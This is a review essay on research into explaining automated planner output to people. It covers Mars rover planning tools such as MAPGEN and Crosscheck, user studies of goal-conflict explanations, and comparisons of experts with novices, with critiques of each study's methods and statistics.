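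Perseverance's planner relies on approximations, such as treating temperatures as constant for around 15 minutes at a time. The simulation that staff use on Earth has to rely on predicted temperatures and battery charge. Gaines counts five anomaly reports about flaws in the planning software during the first year, and the rover lost an activity in two of the five incidents. One of those activities never got into the schedule, partly because of the software. Explaining that failure as a clash of constraints would have been incomplete at best.

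Agrawal and colleagues observe that when the planner schedules an activity at an impossible time, staff can usually look at the schedule and work out which constraint is missing from the model. The cause is harder to find when the planner leaves an activity out. People do even worse at spotting errors when there is no agreed model to check a plan against. Valmeekam and colleagues remark that in such cases people often assume a plausible plan will work even though nobody could carry it out.

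Chakraborti and colleagues' definition of a complete explanation only makes sense if people agree on how to score a plan, so the lack of an agreed score undermines it. Gaines credits the onboard planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving, better use of energy and better spectrometer readings, but there is no agreed way to weigh metres against spectra. Two operators can accept the same facts and still prefer different plans. An explanation can show them what each plan gives up, but it cannot prove either of them wrong, and it gets longer with every objective they care about.

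This also makes explanations harder to test. Without a price list like the one Sukkerd and colleagues supplied, researchers would have to ask experts to rate the decisions, and the experts might disagree for the same reasons the operators do.

### The case for toy domains

*Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) mentions frequent criticism of the field's "obsession with toy examples" and describes a planning competition that took most of its problems from applications. In *Blocks World revisited*, Slaney and Thiébaux (2001) admit that Blocksworld has little direct practical significance, but argue that such domains allow systematic experiments and let researchers isolate features that matter in many kinds of reasoning. They blame the domains' poor reputation largely on researchers who understood them too superficially to design good experiments.

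Their argument was about testing planners, but much of it applies to testing explanations. Researchers can work out the optimal plan for a small Blocksworld problem, so they know for certain whether a participant was right to reject a longer one, but nobody can be that certain about a plan for a rover's day.

Researchers can also change one thing at a time. Two problems can have the same number of blocks and differ only in whether there is a deadlock. If explanations helped with the deadlock and made no difference without it, researchers would learn something about when a plan needs explaining. Choosing such problems takes the kind of understanding that Slaney and Thiébaux ask for. A researcher who knew nothing about deadlocks might choose problems without any, find that explanations made no difference and conclude that explanations don't work, when there had been almost nothing to explain.

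Toy domains also make it easier to compare methods. A researcher could write explanations of the same three-block problem that cite missing rules, alternative plans or goal conflicts, then give each kind to a different group and score every group on the same questions. This would be hard to do with a rover, because each day's problem comes up only once.

None of this guarantees that the results will be relevant elsewhere. In the passage that Cohen quotes, Hanks says researchers must also show that the aspect they studied can be considered on its own, and that what they learned will still hold without the simplifications. This is easier to show for some results than for others. Overlapping activities probably have little effect on whether people read a diagram faster than a paragraph, but whether an explanation helps people reject bad plans depends a good deal on what makes the plans bad.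 A faulty suggestion in Blocksworld breaks a rule that the participant has just read. A planner that works properly never breaks the rules in its model, so when it produces a bad plan, the model is probably missing a rule or a fact, which an explanation based on the same model will also leave out.

Blocksworld studies could include cases where the participant, unusually, knows something that the planner does not. For example, researchers could show participants that block B is cracked and leave the crack out of the planner's model. The researchers would still know the right answer.

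## What can participants learn about a planner in under an hour?

In a session of under an hour, participants have to learn the rules of a problem, the controls of a planning tool and the meaning of its explanations before researchers can measure whether the explanations help. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* reports that the first people to test Eifler and Hoffmann's tool for explaining goal conflicts were six planning researchers. They could skip some of this learning because they already knew the method behind the tool. Three used it with explanations and three without.

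Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) followed this with a much larger test on lay people from Prolific, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They write that real experts would have been the ideal participants but are hard to recruit for basic research on a technology that nobody uses in practice yet.

### Errands, deliveries and a rover

In each round, participants ticked the goals they wanted, and the planner looked for a plan that achieved them all. If it found one, the tool listed the goals the plan achieved, including any the participant had not ticked. About half the participants could then ask why a goal was missing, and the explanation named the goals they would have to give up to get it. If there was no plan, this same group could ask which of the ticked goals conflicted. All participants then ticked a new selection for the next round.

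Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high total. After practising on a smaller problem, they had up to 30 minutes for the main one. Schmalz, Groß and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* that participants never saw the plans themselves. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help anyone check a plan.

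The study used three domains, with at least 100 runs in each (a run is one person working on one domain). *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) describes the same study more fully and includes 20 extra runs in the family domain.

| Domain | Problem | Goal conflicts | Runs by people who had used the tool before | Scores with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Five packages, two trucks, limited fuel | 37 | None | Higher from 15 minutes onwards |
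| Family errands | A parent's afternoon of driving, shopping and lessons | 25 | 77 of 120 | Higher throughout |
| Rover | Ten tasks at four sites, with limited power and set times for sending data | 102 | 48 of 100 | No significant difference |

In the delivery domain, the two groups scored about the same at first, but people without explanations stopped improving sooner. In the rover domain, people with explanations learned faster at first, but the others caught up. Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three domains, including the rover domain, where people with explanations ended up scoring no better than those without.

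Eifler and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that explanations improved people's understanding of the problem. That may be right, but the explanations were available throughout, so participants could look up each conflict instead of remembering it. People with explanations were also not significantly more confident that they knew which goals could be achieved together. Testing understanding would mean removing the explanations, giving participants another problem in the same domain and checking whether the advantage remained.

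Some participants were still learning the rules. When Eifler asked participants who got no explanations what they would have liked to know, 16% of the answers were about conflicts between goals and 14% were about what the problem allowed, such as whether a truck could go back the way it had come. A dispatcher would already know such things, but if novices spend part of their half-hour working them out, their scores partly measure how quickly they learn the rules, whether or not they get explanations.

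### Problems of the right difficulty

Eifler and colleagues needed problems hard enough for explanations to make a difference and easy enough that crowdworkers wouldn't give up. They call this a "knife edge", because the number of possible states and conflicts grows so fast that a slightly larger problem can be far too hard. They mostly used conflicts among three or more goals, since people easily spot and remember conflicts between two. They also tried to avoid goals involved in a large share of the conflicts, because dropping one of those would have made the rest simple. They adjusted the problems after small trial runs.

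An earlier paper on the study, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2021), is based on 40 runs per domain. It describes the delivery problem as a little too easy, because people without explanations had 60% of the available points after six minutes. It describes the rover problem as a little too hard, because both groups had reached only 80% after half an hour. The family problem seemed about right.

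The domain where explanations helped most is therefore the one whose difficulty the researchers thought best suited to showing an effect. This is a sensible way to test whether explanations can help at all, but a poor way to estimate how much they help on average. Nobody adjusts an operator's problems to make explanations useful, so all the goals may be compatible on some days, while on others there may be more conflicts than anyone can read. Eifler and colleagues regard the differences between the domains as artefacts of the study, and expect experts to put much more effort into hard problems than crowdworkers do. Experts probably would, but we can't tell from a study of crowdworkers whether the explanations would then help them.

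The payments also affected how long people worked. In the 40-run version, participants earned £1.50 for reaching 60% of the points and another £1 for reaching 100%. Many left once they had the first bonus. In the full study, half of the participants spent 12 minutes or less on the main problem, so for most people the score at 30 minutes is the score they had when they decided to stop.

In the deliveries task, more of the people with explanations kept working for up to 15 minutes, so part of their later lead may come from the extra time. If the explanations encouraged them to continue, that is a benefit, but it matters less to an operator who has to keep working until the plan is acceptable.

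### Who stays in the data

Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they asked no questions about the main problem. They mention a 25% dropout rate among first-time users, but according to a footnote in the earlier paper, these "drop-outs" were the people who asked no questions. All of them knew how to ask, because the tool had required at least one question during practice.

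Participants in the group without explanations could not ask questions, so none of them could fail this test. Eifler reports that, across the three domains, the researchers excluded 31 of 139 first-time participants with explanations (22%) and 5 of 92 without (5%).

Random assignment makes two groups comparable, and removing people from only one of them can undo that. Suppose explanations have no effect, and a quarter of each group makes little effort and scores 40% while the rest score 80%. Both groups average 70%. If researchers remove the low-effort people from the explanation group alone, its average rises to 80%, and explanations appear to raise scores by 10 percentage points.

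The bias is unknown, and it could even go the other way if the people who asked no questions were good at the task and didn't need help. One participant avoided questions on purpose, saying they were "not a person who would like to ask questions", but skilled and unskilled people could both have that preference. The researchers could settle this by comparing all participants in the groups to which they were first assigned.

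That comparison would also be more useful to someone deciding whether to give operators such a tool, because some operators will ignore it. Leaving out the people who ignored the tool makes sense only for estimating how much explanations help those who read them. The comparison group should then contain only people who would have asked questions if they could, but nobody knows who those people were.

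Schmalz and colleagues used a stricter rule in their follow-up, where everyone had explanations. They dropped any run in which the participant asked fewer than two questions, but this removed only 16 of 270 runs. Participants had watched an instructional video, passed a comprehension check and earned at least £18 for a longer session. The earlier dropout may therefore have had more to do with the instructions and pay than with the explanations.

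### People who came back

Eifler and colleagues ran the delivery domain first, then the family domain, then the rover domain. They invited people back for the later domains and kept each person in the same group, with or without explanations. Among people who received explanations in the rover domain, returning participants scored higher than newcomers. By the end, the difference in average scores had a p-value of 0.05, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 20 if experience made no difference.

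This compares 23 people with 27. Among returning participants only, the 23 with explanations scored higher than the 25 without, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40 at the end). The study is therefore only weak evidence that explanations become more useful with practice.

Schmalz and colleagues report that they invited back people who had made meaningful progress the first time, and some of those people accepted. This group might have beaten the newcomers even without practice. In the 40-run version, returning participants also did better than newcomers when neither group had explanations, so their advantage didn't come only from experience with explanations.

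The order of the domains makes them harder to compare, because everyone was new to the tool in the delivery domain, while most runs in the family domain came from people who had used it before. Some of the strong result for family errands could come from practice rather than from the familiar subject. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, because returning participants with explanations were ahead of newcomers only in the first 15 minutes, and that lead was not significant.

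Practice changed how people used the explanations. Newcomers often tried several selections of goals before asking a question, whereas returning participants in the family domain tended to ask straight away.

Schmalz and colleagues wanted to test more than how easy a tool is to learn, since specialists who plan for a Mars rover every day would know their tool well. They gave 90 people 20 minutes on each of the three domains, in one sitting. One group had the 2022 tool, another had a version that drew the conflicts as a diagram, and a third had a version that used the list of conflicts without computing any plans. Neither change brought a consistent advantage. The only significant difference in scores favoured the 2022 tool over the version without plans, but the paper places it in the family domain in one passage and in the delivery domain in others. Because all three groups had explanations,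 the study can't show whether explanations help experienced users more than beginners. An hour of practice is also very little compared with months of daily use.

### Chat or fixed questions

In *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues presented a conversational tool that explains goal conflicts to domain experts, and announced a user study. For that study, published in 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues recruited lay people.

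One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and received templated answers. The other group, of 66, typed their own questions or clicked on suggested ones. A language model (GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025) interpreted each question, a separate program found the relevant conflicts, and the language model then worded the answer. Participants had up to ten minutes to practise on an easy problem with two conflicts, then 15 minutes on the far harder family afternoon problem.

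People rated the chat version significantly more helpful for improving their plans and for making the task easier, but plans made with chat scored on average only 0.3 points higher out of 27. Individual scores typically varied by more than 4 points. These figures give a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of chat of 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a large benefit on this problem is unlikely.

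The ratings may reflect convenience. People with chat asked about half as many questions as those with the fixed list (11 on average, against 23), but one chat question could cover many goals, while people with the list had to ask about each goal separately. The tool had suggested 62% of the questions chat users asked, and a popular suggestion was to ask whether any more goals would fit.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the chat questions, and the model had correctly identified what the person was asking in 91. They did not measure whether its summaries of the explanations were accurate, so some of the answers people found helpful may have been wrong. A wrong answer would matter more to an operator, who might repeat it at an approval meeting.

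In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the group with the fixed list showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for domain experts, but they see this difference as support for their suspicion that experts, who would ask more complex questions, would get more out of the chat version. However, the correlation may arise because keen participants both ask more questions and score higher, and the number of questions people ask is a poor guide to how complex those questions are.

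This study's exclusion rule applied more equally to both groups than the 2022 study's rule did, because both groups had explanations and everyone had to use them at least once. The rule still left out anyone who ignored the explanations.

### After the first session

People's habits can take several sessions to settle. *Not Just Novelty* (2024) followed 12 people through ten sessions with an AI workflow. Eleven came to feel they fully understood it, after about four sessions on average. By then they could anticipate its output, and ten people had settled on their own version of the workflow. If planners are similar, most experiments on plan explanations end before people's habits have formed.

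People's opinions of a system also change as they use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. Helpfulness ratings from the first half-hour with a planner may also change with further use.

People may stop reading explanations that they read at first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) concludes that people probably don't read explanations in detail when the task is easy and the AI's suggestion matches their own first choice. An operator with a good planner is usually in that position. Repetition may add to the problem. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) found that people probably needed less time for later explanations because parts of them stayed the same, and suggests monitoring whether attention is falling. Participants in Eifler and colleagues' study typically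 asked fewer than 12 questions, which is too few for them to get very bored. The study also excluded anyone who stopped asking questions altogether between practice and the main problem.

Reading less can also be a sensible result of learning. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), both experts and lay people mostly intervened less in a model's judgements over the experiment, but lay people kept intervening at the same rate when those judgements were wrong. Attention also doesn't always fade. In *Time2Stop* (2024), which tested prompts to put down one's smartphone, people became more responsive over several weeks to prompts that adapted to them, and the increase was larger when the prompts came with explanations (64%, against 19% without). But those explanations appeared automatically, whereas people in the planning studies had to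 request them.

None of the planning experiments described here tested what people remembered later, though an operator may run into the same conflict again months later. Even the participants who came back in 2022 moved on to a new domain each time, so their scores don't measure whether they remembered the conflicts from the previous one.

Participants in short sessions are also unlikely to see a planner fail. If a planner failed as often as Perseverance lost activities to flaws in its planning software, someone who looked at ten plans would have roughly a one in ten chance of seeing a failure. Researchers can plant a fault so that everyone sees one, but a participant who started using the planner 20 minutes ago may still be checking everything, whereas an operator may see the first serious fault after months of plans that worked.

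## Do experts and novices use explanations differently when given the same task?

To find out whether training changes how people use explanations, researchers have to give trained and untrained people the same task, with and without explanations. They then need to compare how much the explanations help each group, not just which group scores higher. Suppose explanations raise novices' scores from 50 to 70 and experts' scores from 80 to 85. The explanations add 20 points for novices but only 5 for experts, a difference statisticians call an interaction between explanation and expertise. Very few studies have looked for one, and they define "expert" in very different ways.

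### Scheduling software

Cortellessa and Cesta pointed out in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems* (2006) that researchers had put far more effort into building planning tools that share the work with a person than into evaluating them. The two used methods from experimental psychology to study when people leave a problem to the program, when they turn to explanations, and whether experts and non-experts differ in either respect.

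In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants could either hand a problem over to a scheduling program or solve it together with the program (Cortellessa, Giuliani and colleagues, *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving*, 2005). The effect of expertise on this choice depended on how hard the problem was. A study that uses problems of only one difficulty could therefore give a misleading picture of what experts do in general. This is a concern for experiments like the 2022 test of goal-conflict explanations, where the researchers adjusted the difficulty to suit crowdworkers. A problem that is just hard enough for a crowdworker may be too easy for an expert to need an explanation.

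Cortellessa and colleagues also found that people used explanations more often when problem solving failed. If experts fail less often than novices, they will probably ask for explanations less often, even if they are just as likely to ask after a failure. A fair comparison would count requests after failures separately from requests after successes.

### Air traffic controllers

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compared 11 experienced controllers with 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts averaged 15 years of operational experience, mostly directing aircraft en route between airports. Seven were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to finish their training and could already resolve conflicts between aircraft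 in a simulator, so they knew far more about the work than a crowdworker would.

In the experiment, a program suggested how to keep aircraft apart when their routes would bring them too close together. It used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible solutions, keeps mostly the better ones, and repeatedly alters and combines them. The program scored each solution on how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns they needed. One display showed only the recommended routes and the orders the controller should give. The other added a heatmap of the routes the program had tried, with green where the aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles apart and red where they would come closer. For example, the heatmap could show a controller that one aircraft could fly straight on or turn left, while two others had to turn left.

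Every participant used both displays, in random order, with a warm-up before each scenario that counted. The session took less than 90 minutes. Participants filled in questionnaires and wore scalp electrodes, and Cartocci and colleagues used the brain signals to estimate mental workload and acceptance of the tool.

With the heatmap, estimated workload was lower and participants were more willing to use the tool. Neither effect differed significantly between experts and students. But whichever display they used, students were more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to make more difference to their work.

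The evidence that the heatmap helped at all is weak. Cartocci and colleagues tested four measures and found an effect on two, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.048. Neither result would pass a standard correction for testing four measures, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. None of the four measures shows whether controllers accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones.

### Video gamers

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming expertise levels*, Zhou (2023) had 42 people play a search-and-rescue game with a simulated robot. In one version, the robot reported what it had found and suggested what to do, such as removing a large rock together. In the other, it also said that it could remove the rock alone, how many seconds they would save by working together, and that it would wait. Everyone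 played both versions in a session of 30 to 40 minutes.

Zhou defined expertise by how often participants said they played video games and how well they did in a three-minute practice game. This gave 14 beginners, 16 intermediate players and 12 experts, including two people who rarely played but did exceptionally well in the practice game. Zhou settled on these groups after collecting the data and trying an automatic grouping method, which found no sensible clusters.

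The table gives the p-values for both studies. The last column shows whether the effect of the fuller explanation depended on expertise.

| Study | Measure | Effect of fuller explanation | Effect of expertise | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartocci and colleagues | Workload, from brain signals | 0.034 | 0.454 | 0.939 |
| Cartocci and colleagues | Acceptance, from brain signals | 0.070 | 0.094 | 0.421 |
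| Cartocci and colleagues | Willingness to use the tool | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.427 |
| Cartocci and colleagues | Expected effect on own work | 0.620 | below 0.001 | 0.568 |
| Zhou | Workload, from a questionnaire | 0.980 | 0.340 | 0.231 |
| Zhou | Game score | 0.957 | 0.122 | 0.409 |
| Zhou | Satisfaction with explanations | 0.241 | 0.661 | 0.373 |
| Zhou | Trust in the robot | 0.480 | 0.717 | 0.084 |

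None of the eight interactions is significant. The lowest p-value is 0.084, and even if there were no real interactions, eight independent tests would have about an even chance of producing a p-value that low or lower.

However, these studies could easily have missed a real difference. In the controller study, the heatmap changed estimated workload by almost the same amount in both groups. But the study had only 21 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends to about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.5, they would need about 64 people in each group, and Cartocci and colleagues mention that even a few controllers are hard to recruit.

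Zhou also asked participants which version they preferred, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The overall figures imply that 7 people (one in six) preferred the longer messages, while the figures for each group imply that 15 did (half of the intermediate players and 58% of the experts). Also, 12 of the 28 people who gave a reason for their preference mentioned something other than the messages, such as the robot's speed.

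Both studies are only indirect evidence about plan explanations. The heatmap shows which routes are safe, but not why the program chose one safe route over another, and it covers a single conflict between aircraft rather than a day's work. The rescue robot's explanations each covered one suggestion, and Zhou's experts were skilled at games and at using a keyboard but not at rescue work, so they count as novices in the terms used here.

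The package-delivery experiment by Kumar and colleagues is more relevant here, because participants had to repair a plan after receiving an explanation. Only those who had studied computer science did better with diagrams than with text alone. This difference between the groups may be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the success rates gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the interaction. The experiment also compared two forms of explanation, so it can't show whether computer scientists benefit more than other people from having an explanation at all.

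### What experts want explained

Two surveys asked experts which explanations they would want. The experts were mostly people who develop or study planners, and neither survey included novices.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *How experts explain motion planner output*, sent a questionnaire to people who worked on motion planning, the calculation of how a robot should move its body to reach a position without hitting anything. They accepted anyone with at least a year's experience, and the median was four years. Of the 29 who took part, 26 were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or university faculty, and only one worked in industry.

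The questionnaire covered planning failures and unexpected movements. Participants added that they wanted to know why a planner had taken so long and why it had not found a lower-cost solution. Several also said that an explanation should include why two constraints conflict, not just that they do.

When Brandão and colleagues asked participants for typical reasons for failures, many answers were about the algorithm, such as a badly chosen setting. When asked which explanations would be useful, participants talked more about the problem itself, such as how close an object was or how cluttered the room was, and often suggested pictures. So even people who understood the algorithm wanted explanations that someone without that knowledge could follow. If operators want the same, they may not need a completely different kind of explanation from novices.

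Brandão, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, studied planners that direct many robots or vehicles at once. They interviewed four experts for about an hour each, three of them from industry, whose work covered warehouses, mining, construction and computer games. Another ten people filled in a questionnaire. They counted as experts because they had published on such planners or had worked with them for at least a year.

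Many of the questions that participants in Brandão and colleagues' study wanted answered were about a single plan, such as why a robot took a particular route or why there was no plan at all. Others were about patterns, such as why congestion kept occurring in the same place, which someone who sees three plans in half an hour is unlikely to ask. Participants also wanted to know how to change a warehouse layout to reduce congestion, a decision that novices in the experiments never had to make. Several suggested explaining a plan as a chain of events, in which one robot's wait delays a second robot, which then delays a third. Brandão and colleagues found that existing research dealt with only a small part of what participants wanted to know.

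These answers show what experts think they would use, which may differ from what they would use in practice. A warehouse supervisor might also have little interest in some questions a developer would ask, such as why one algorithm outperforms another.

### Why expertise might matter

Explanations that help novices can hinder people who already know the material. In 1998, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller reported experiments with electrical trainees. Inexperienced trainees learned more from circuit diagrams with explanatory text built in, but more experienced trainees learned more from the diagrams alone. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect and usually attribute it to the effort of reading familiar information and matching it to what one already knows, which leaves less attention for the rest of the task.

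In theory, model reconciliation avoids this problem, because it gives people only the facts and rules their own model lacks. But a planner that assumes everyone is a novice will explain many things an operator already knows.

If the expertise reversal effect applied to the controllers, the heatmap should have helped the experts less than the students, or even increased their workload. The brain measurements show no sign of either. But the students were nearly qualified, so both groups may have been past the point where such an effect would appear. Also, the trainees in the 1998 experiments were trying to learn, whereas the controllers were trying to resolve a conflict, and text that slows learning won't necessarily worsen a decision.

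Zhou had predicted roughly the opposite, that skilled gamers would do better with more information because they can process more of it. The two predictions are compatible because they concern different kinds of expertise. Someone who already knows the content of an explanation has less need to read it, while someone who processes information quickly can easily read more of it. An experienced operator may have both kinds of expertise, so the effects could partly cancel out.

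Experts may also notice that a planner's model is wrong. In interviews, some of the experienced controllers said the program missed strategies they used themselves, such as spreading penalties across several flights. The program scored solutions on conflicts, route lengths and turns, but not on fairness between flights, so a heatmap of the routes it had tried could not have addressed their objection. Controllers, especially students, sometimes doubted themselves when the program's solution differed from their own. In an experiment where the software is always right, participants who reacted this way would score higher than those who questioned the program.

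Operators with firm views may want explanations that address their own alternatives. In the experiment reported in *RADAR-X* (2020), participants chose a plan and then saw the program's suggestion, which broke the rules they had been given. The explanation revealed rules that the researchers had held back. A fair number of participants then asked for a comparison with an alternative of their own. *RADAR-X* argues that scientists who plan real missions would have stronger expectations and so would need such comparisons more, but the experiment did not test this.

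Habits from older tools could matter too. Cortellessa and Cesta (2004), who worked on a planning tool for the Mars Express spacecraft, observed that users tend to keep to their traditional way of working and are sceptical of programs whose workings they can't see. In Toulouse, the experts ended up favouring the plain display. Participants liked that it was simple and resembled the tools already used for en-route traffic, while the experts worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. But the experts were 41 on average and the students 22, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from that of age. Studies of professionals alone, such as military operators or ship's officers, can show such habits but not whether novices would have behaved differently.

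### Why it might not

Experts and novices may need the same explanation when what they lack is a fact about the situation or the result of a long calculation. An air traffic controller with 15 years' experience has never seen today's set of aircraft before, and nobody can keep track of hundreds of goal conflicts in their head. Experts and novices may also both be new to the software.

Redundant explanations do less harm when people can ignore them. In the 1998 experiments, the text was part of the diagram, so trainees could hardly avoid reading it. Many planning tools, however, provide explanations only on request. Both experts and students in Toulouse would most like to call up the program's help on demand, when the workload was high or the situation complex.

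The measurements so far suggest that explanations affect experts and novices in much the same way, but this evidence is weak because the samples were so small. The interviews with controllers suggest a difference. The experts said they needed more explanation before they could trust the program, yet they preferred the display without explanations. These views are easier to reconcile if the timing of explanations matters, and participants considered the heatmap more suitable for training and planning than for live traffic. If an experiment offers explanations only at the moment of decision, researchers would miss any effect of timing and might conclude that experts don't want explanations, even if the experts would have welcomed them the day before.

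## What did Mars rover operators need from planners they used every day?

The air traffic controllers in Toulouse spent less than 90 minutes with their program. NASA's rover staff have used planners for years, starting with Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004. Most of what we know about their experience comes from the people who built the planners.

For Spirit and Opportunity, a staff member called the tactical activity planner used a program named MAPGEN to turn the scientists' requests into a plan for the next Martian day. The scientists asked for more than the rover could do so that the plan would leave no time or energy unused. Staff had 19.5 hours to study the previous day's data, agree on a plan and write the commands. On earlier missions, people had usually planned by hand and used software mainly to simulate the plan and find broken rules.

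### Plans that operators could defend

MAPGEN could plan a whole day automatically. Bresina and colleagues report that this "plan everything" function worked well and produced nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. The plans tended to lack a structure that people could easily follow, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also did not reflect preferences that nobody had put into the model, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing.

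Instead, operators picked a few requests at a time and told MAPGEN to fit them into the plan so far. They could also give a rough time for a single activity, and the program would look for a place near it. The finished plan was much like one from the "plan everything" function, but the operator had watched each addition and made adjustments along the way. This approach also meant they had a complete plan at almost any moment if time ran out.

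MAPGEN made this easier by changing as little of the plan as possible. When an operator dragged an activity to a new time, the program moved other activities only as far as the constraints required, and it blocked any move that would break a constraint. Building a plan in small steps serves partly as an explanation. An operator who adds a drive and sees the photographs move by 20 minutes learns something about why they are scheduled when they are, and can repeat it at the meeting.

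The "plan everything" function had two faults, so its unpopularity doesn't prove that a good explanation would have made it popular. An operator should change a plan that drops an observation the scientists care about, no matter how well the operator understands the plan. Bresina and colleagues also give no figures for how often operators used each function.

### Explanations with hundreds of constraints

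Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the "clearest lesson" from watching people use MAPGEN. Operators especially needed to know why the program could not do something, such as insert an activity at a certain time or move it past a limit. Bresina and colleagues believe such explanations would also have helped greatly in training.

MAPGEN did offer one form of explanation. It could show a minimal set of conflicting constraints, where dropping any one of them would end that conflict. Operators found this useful while editing constraints. While a plan was being built or changed, only the program's developers used it, to find bugs. The sets that came up during planning could contain hundreds of constraints, too many for someone short of time to read.

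The operators' training can't explain the difference, because the same people used the same kind of explanation in the same job. The length of the explanations can probably explain it, although the operators also knew the constraints they were editing better than the ones MAPGEN had added itself.

MAPGEN added such constraints whenever two activities could not overlap. If both needed the rover's arm, for example, the program had to put one of them first, and the choice could be arbitrary. An activity the operator added later might conflict with that order. The explanation then had to include that order and the lengths of the activities involved. Since an activity's length depended on its smaller steps, the explanation included all of those as well.

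Bresina and colleagues were working on ways to shorten these explanations. They first replaced the small steps of an activity with its total duration, then merged chains of durations and familiar constraints into single statements. On examples from the mission, this typically cut explanations to a tenth of their length, so one with 300 statements would still have 30. They also suggested summarising long runs of MAPGEN's own ordering decisions. Because a summary might itself be puzzling, they wanted operators to be able to expand any part of it, but they report no test of the summaries on operators.

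Many of the other shortcomings they list are about control. Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but they could not tell MAPGEN that wider spacing was better. Operators wanted to freeze part of a plan, or to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged the plan. They would also have benefited from answers to questions about trade-offs, such as what the rover would have to give up to drive further, or which parts of a panorama would fit. Eifler and colleagues' goal-conflict explanations answer similar questions, so at least some of the laboratory research addresses a need that arose in real operations.

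### Crosscheck

The designers of the planning tool for the next rover, Curiosity, added an advice feature in response to feedback from the 2004 mission. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has Crosscheck, the tool that finds the smallest combination of constraints keeping an activity out of the plan. Agrawal and colleagues write that in realistic plans, these combinations have never had more than three constraints.

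Crosscheck's explanations are shorter than MAPGEN's partly because it sorts constraints into a few broad types, such as time windows and shared equipment. It probably also helps that the planner is simple and never moves an activity once it has placed it. Crosscheck can therefore treat placed activities as fixed and report only what is in the way. A planner that searched more widely might find better plans, but explaining why an activity didn't fit would take longer.

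To find what kept an activity out of the schedule, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only about half of the activities that came before it. If the missing activity now fits, the obstacle is among the activities left out; otherwise, it is among those that remain. Crosscheck keeps halving the possibilities, so it needs at most six reruns to search 35 activities.

Energy shortages need a different explanation, because there may be no single activity that causes them. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a given time, with the largest users first. In one example, the three largest are heaters, which nobody had requested directly. The list shows operators where they could save energy, but they have to decide what to change. For instance, they usually can't stop an activity from needing the arm, but they may be able to allow it more time.

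Agrawal and colleagues held weekly sessions in which the intended users made plans and used Crosscheck to work out what had gone wrong. Users could usually tell what to change from the short notes alone. People without a scheduling background found some terms unfamiliar, such as "valid intervals", the periods when an activity would satisfy a constraint. They also had to know that the planner places activities in order of priority. Agrawal and colleagues expected new users to need in-depth training in addition to the three-part explanation.

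This evidence is encouraging but thin. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how often they misread an explanation or how long they would have needed without Crosscheck. The users had also helped shape the tool with their feedback, so they may have understood it better than a colleague seeing it for the first time.

### Practice before autonomy

Perseverance's staff began planning with time windows and other constraints while the rover still followed a fixed timetable. The planning tool supported both the old system and the new one, so staff could practise the new way of planning before the rover used it.

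Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) remark in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that users already knew what they wanted and that the trick was to get them to be open about it from the start. That may be hard if Smith is right that people often discover what they want only when they see what is possible. Constraint-based planning gave staff time to discover what they wanted while a mistake in a time range was still harmless.

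The mission then introduced the onboard planner in stages. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes most of them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Staff tested the new system from planning to execution on a replica rover on Earth |
| April to September 2023 | Teams worked through sample plans in tabletop exercises |
| May to July 2023 | The planner controlled Perseverance in three trials, the first lasting about 30 minutes and the last a whole Martian day |
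| July 2023 | Instructors taught seven training sessions, with over 10 hours of material, to more than 150 staff |
| August 2023 | Staff rehearsed real planning shifts with the replica rover |
| 5 October 2023 | The onboard planner took over, but could not change the order of activities |
| May 2024 | The last of the features that the operations team wanted became available |

The August rehearsal took place over nearly two weeks. Staff planned one day of activities for the replica, studied the data it sent back and used them to plan the next day. They had to do this on days off from operating the real rover, and Waldram notes that Mars missions rarely, if ever, attempt such a rehearsal once a rover is at work. One goal was for staff to understand the whole process, from the planning tools to what the rover does and how to interpret its data. Waldram marks this goal as met but mentions no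 test of what staff understood.

Staff already knew the rover, but they still had ten hours of training in planning, reading the results and dealing with anomalies. That is about 20 times as long as a typical session with crowdworkers. Hazelrig and colleagues write that a simple idea took a seminar to teach, and a complicated one also required more automation in the tools. The people leading operations also needed time to see for themselves how the system worked before staff could trust it fully.

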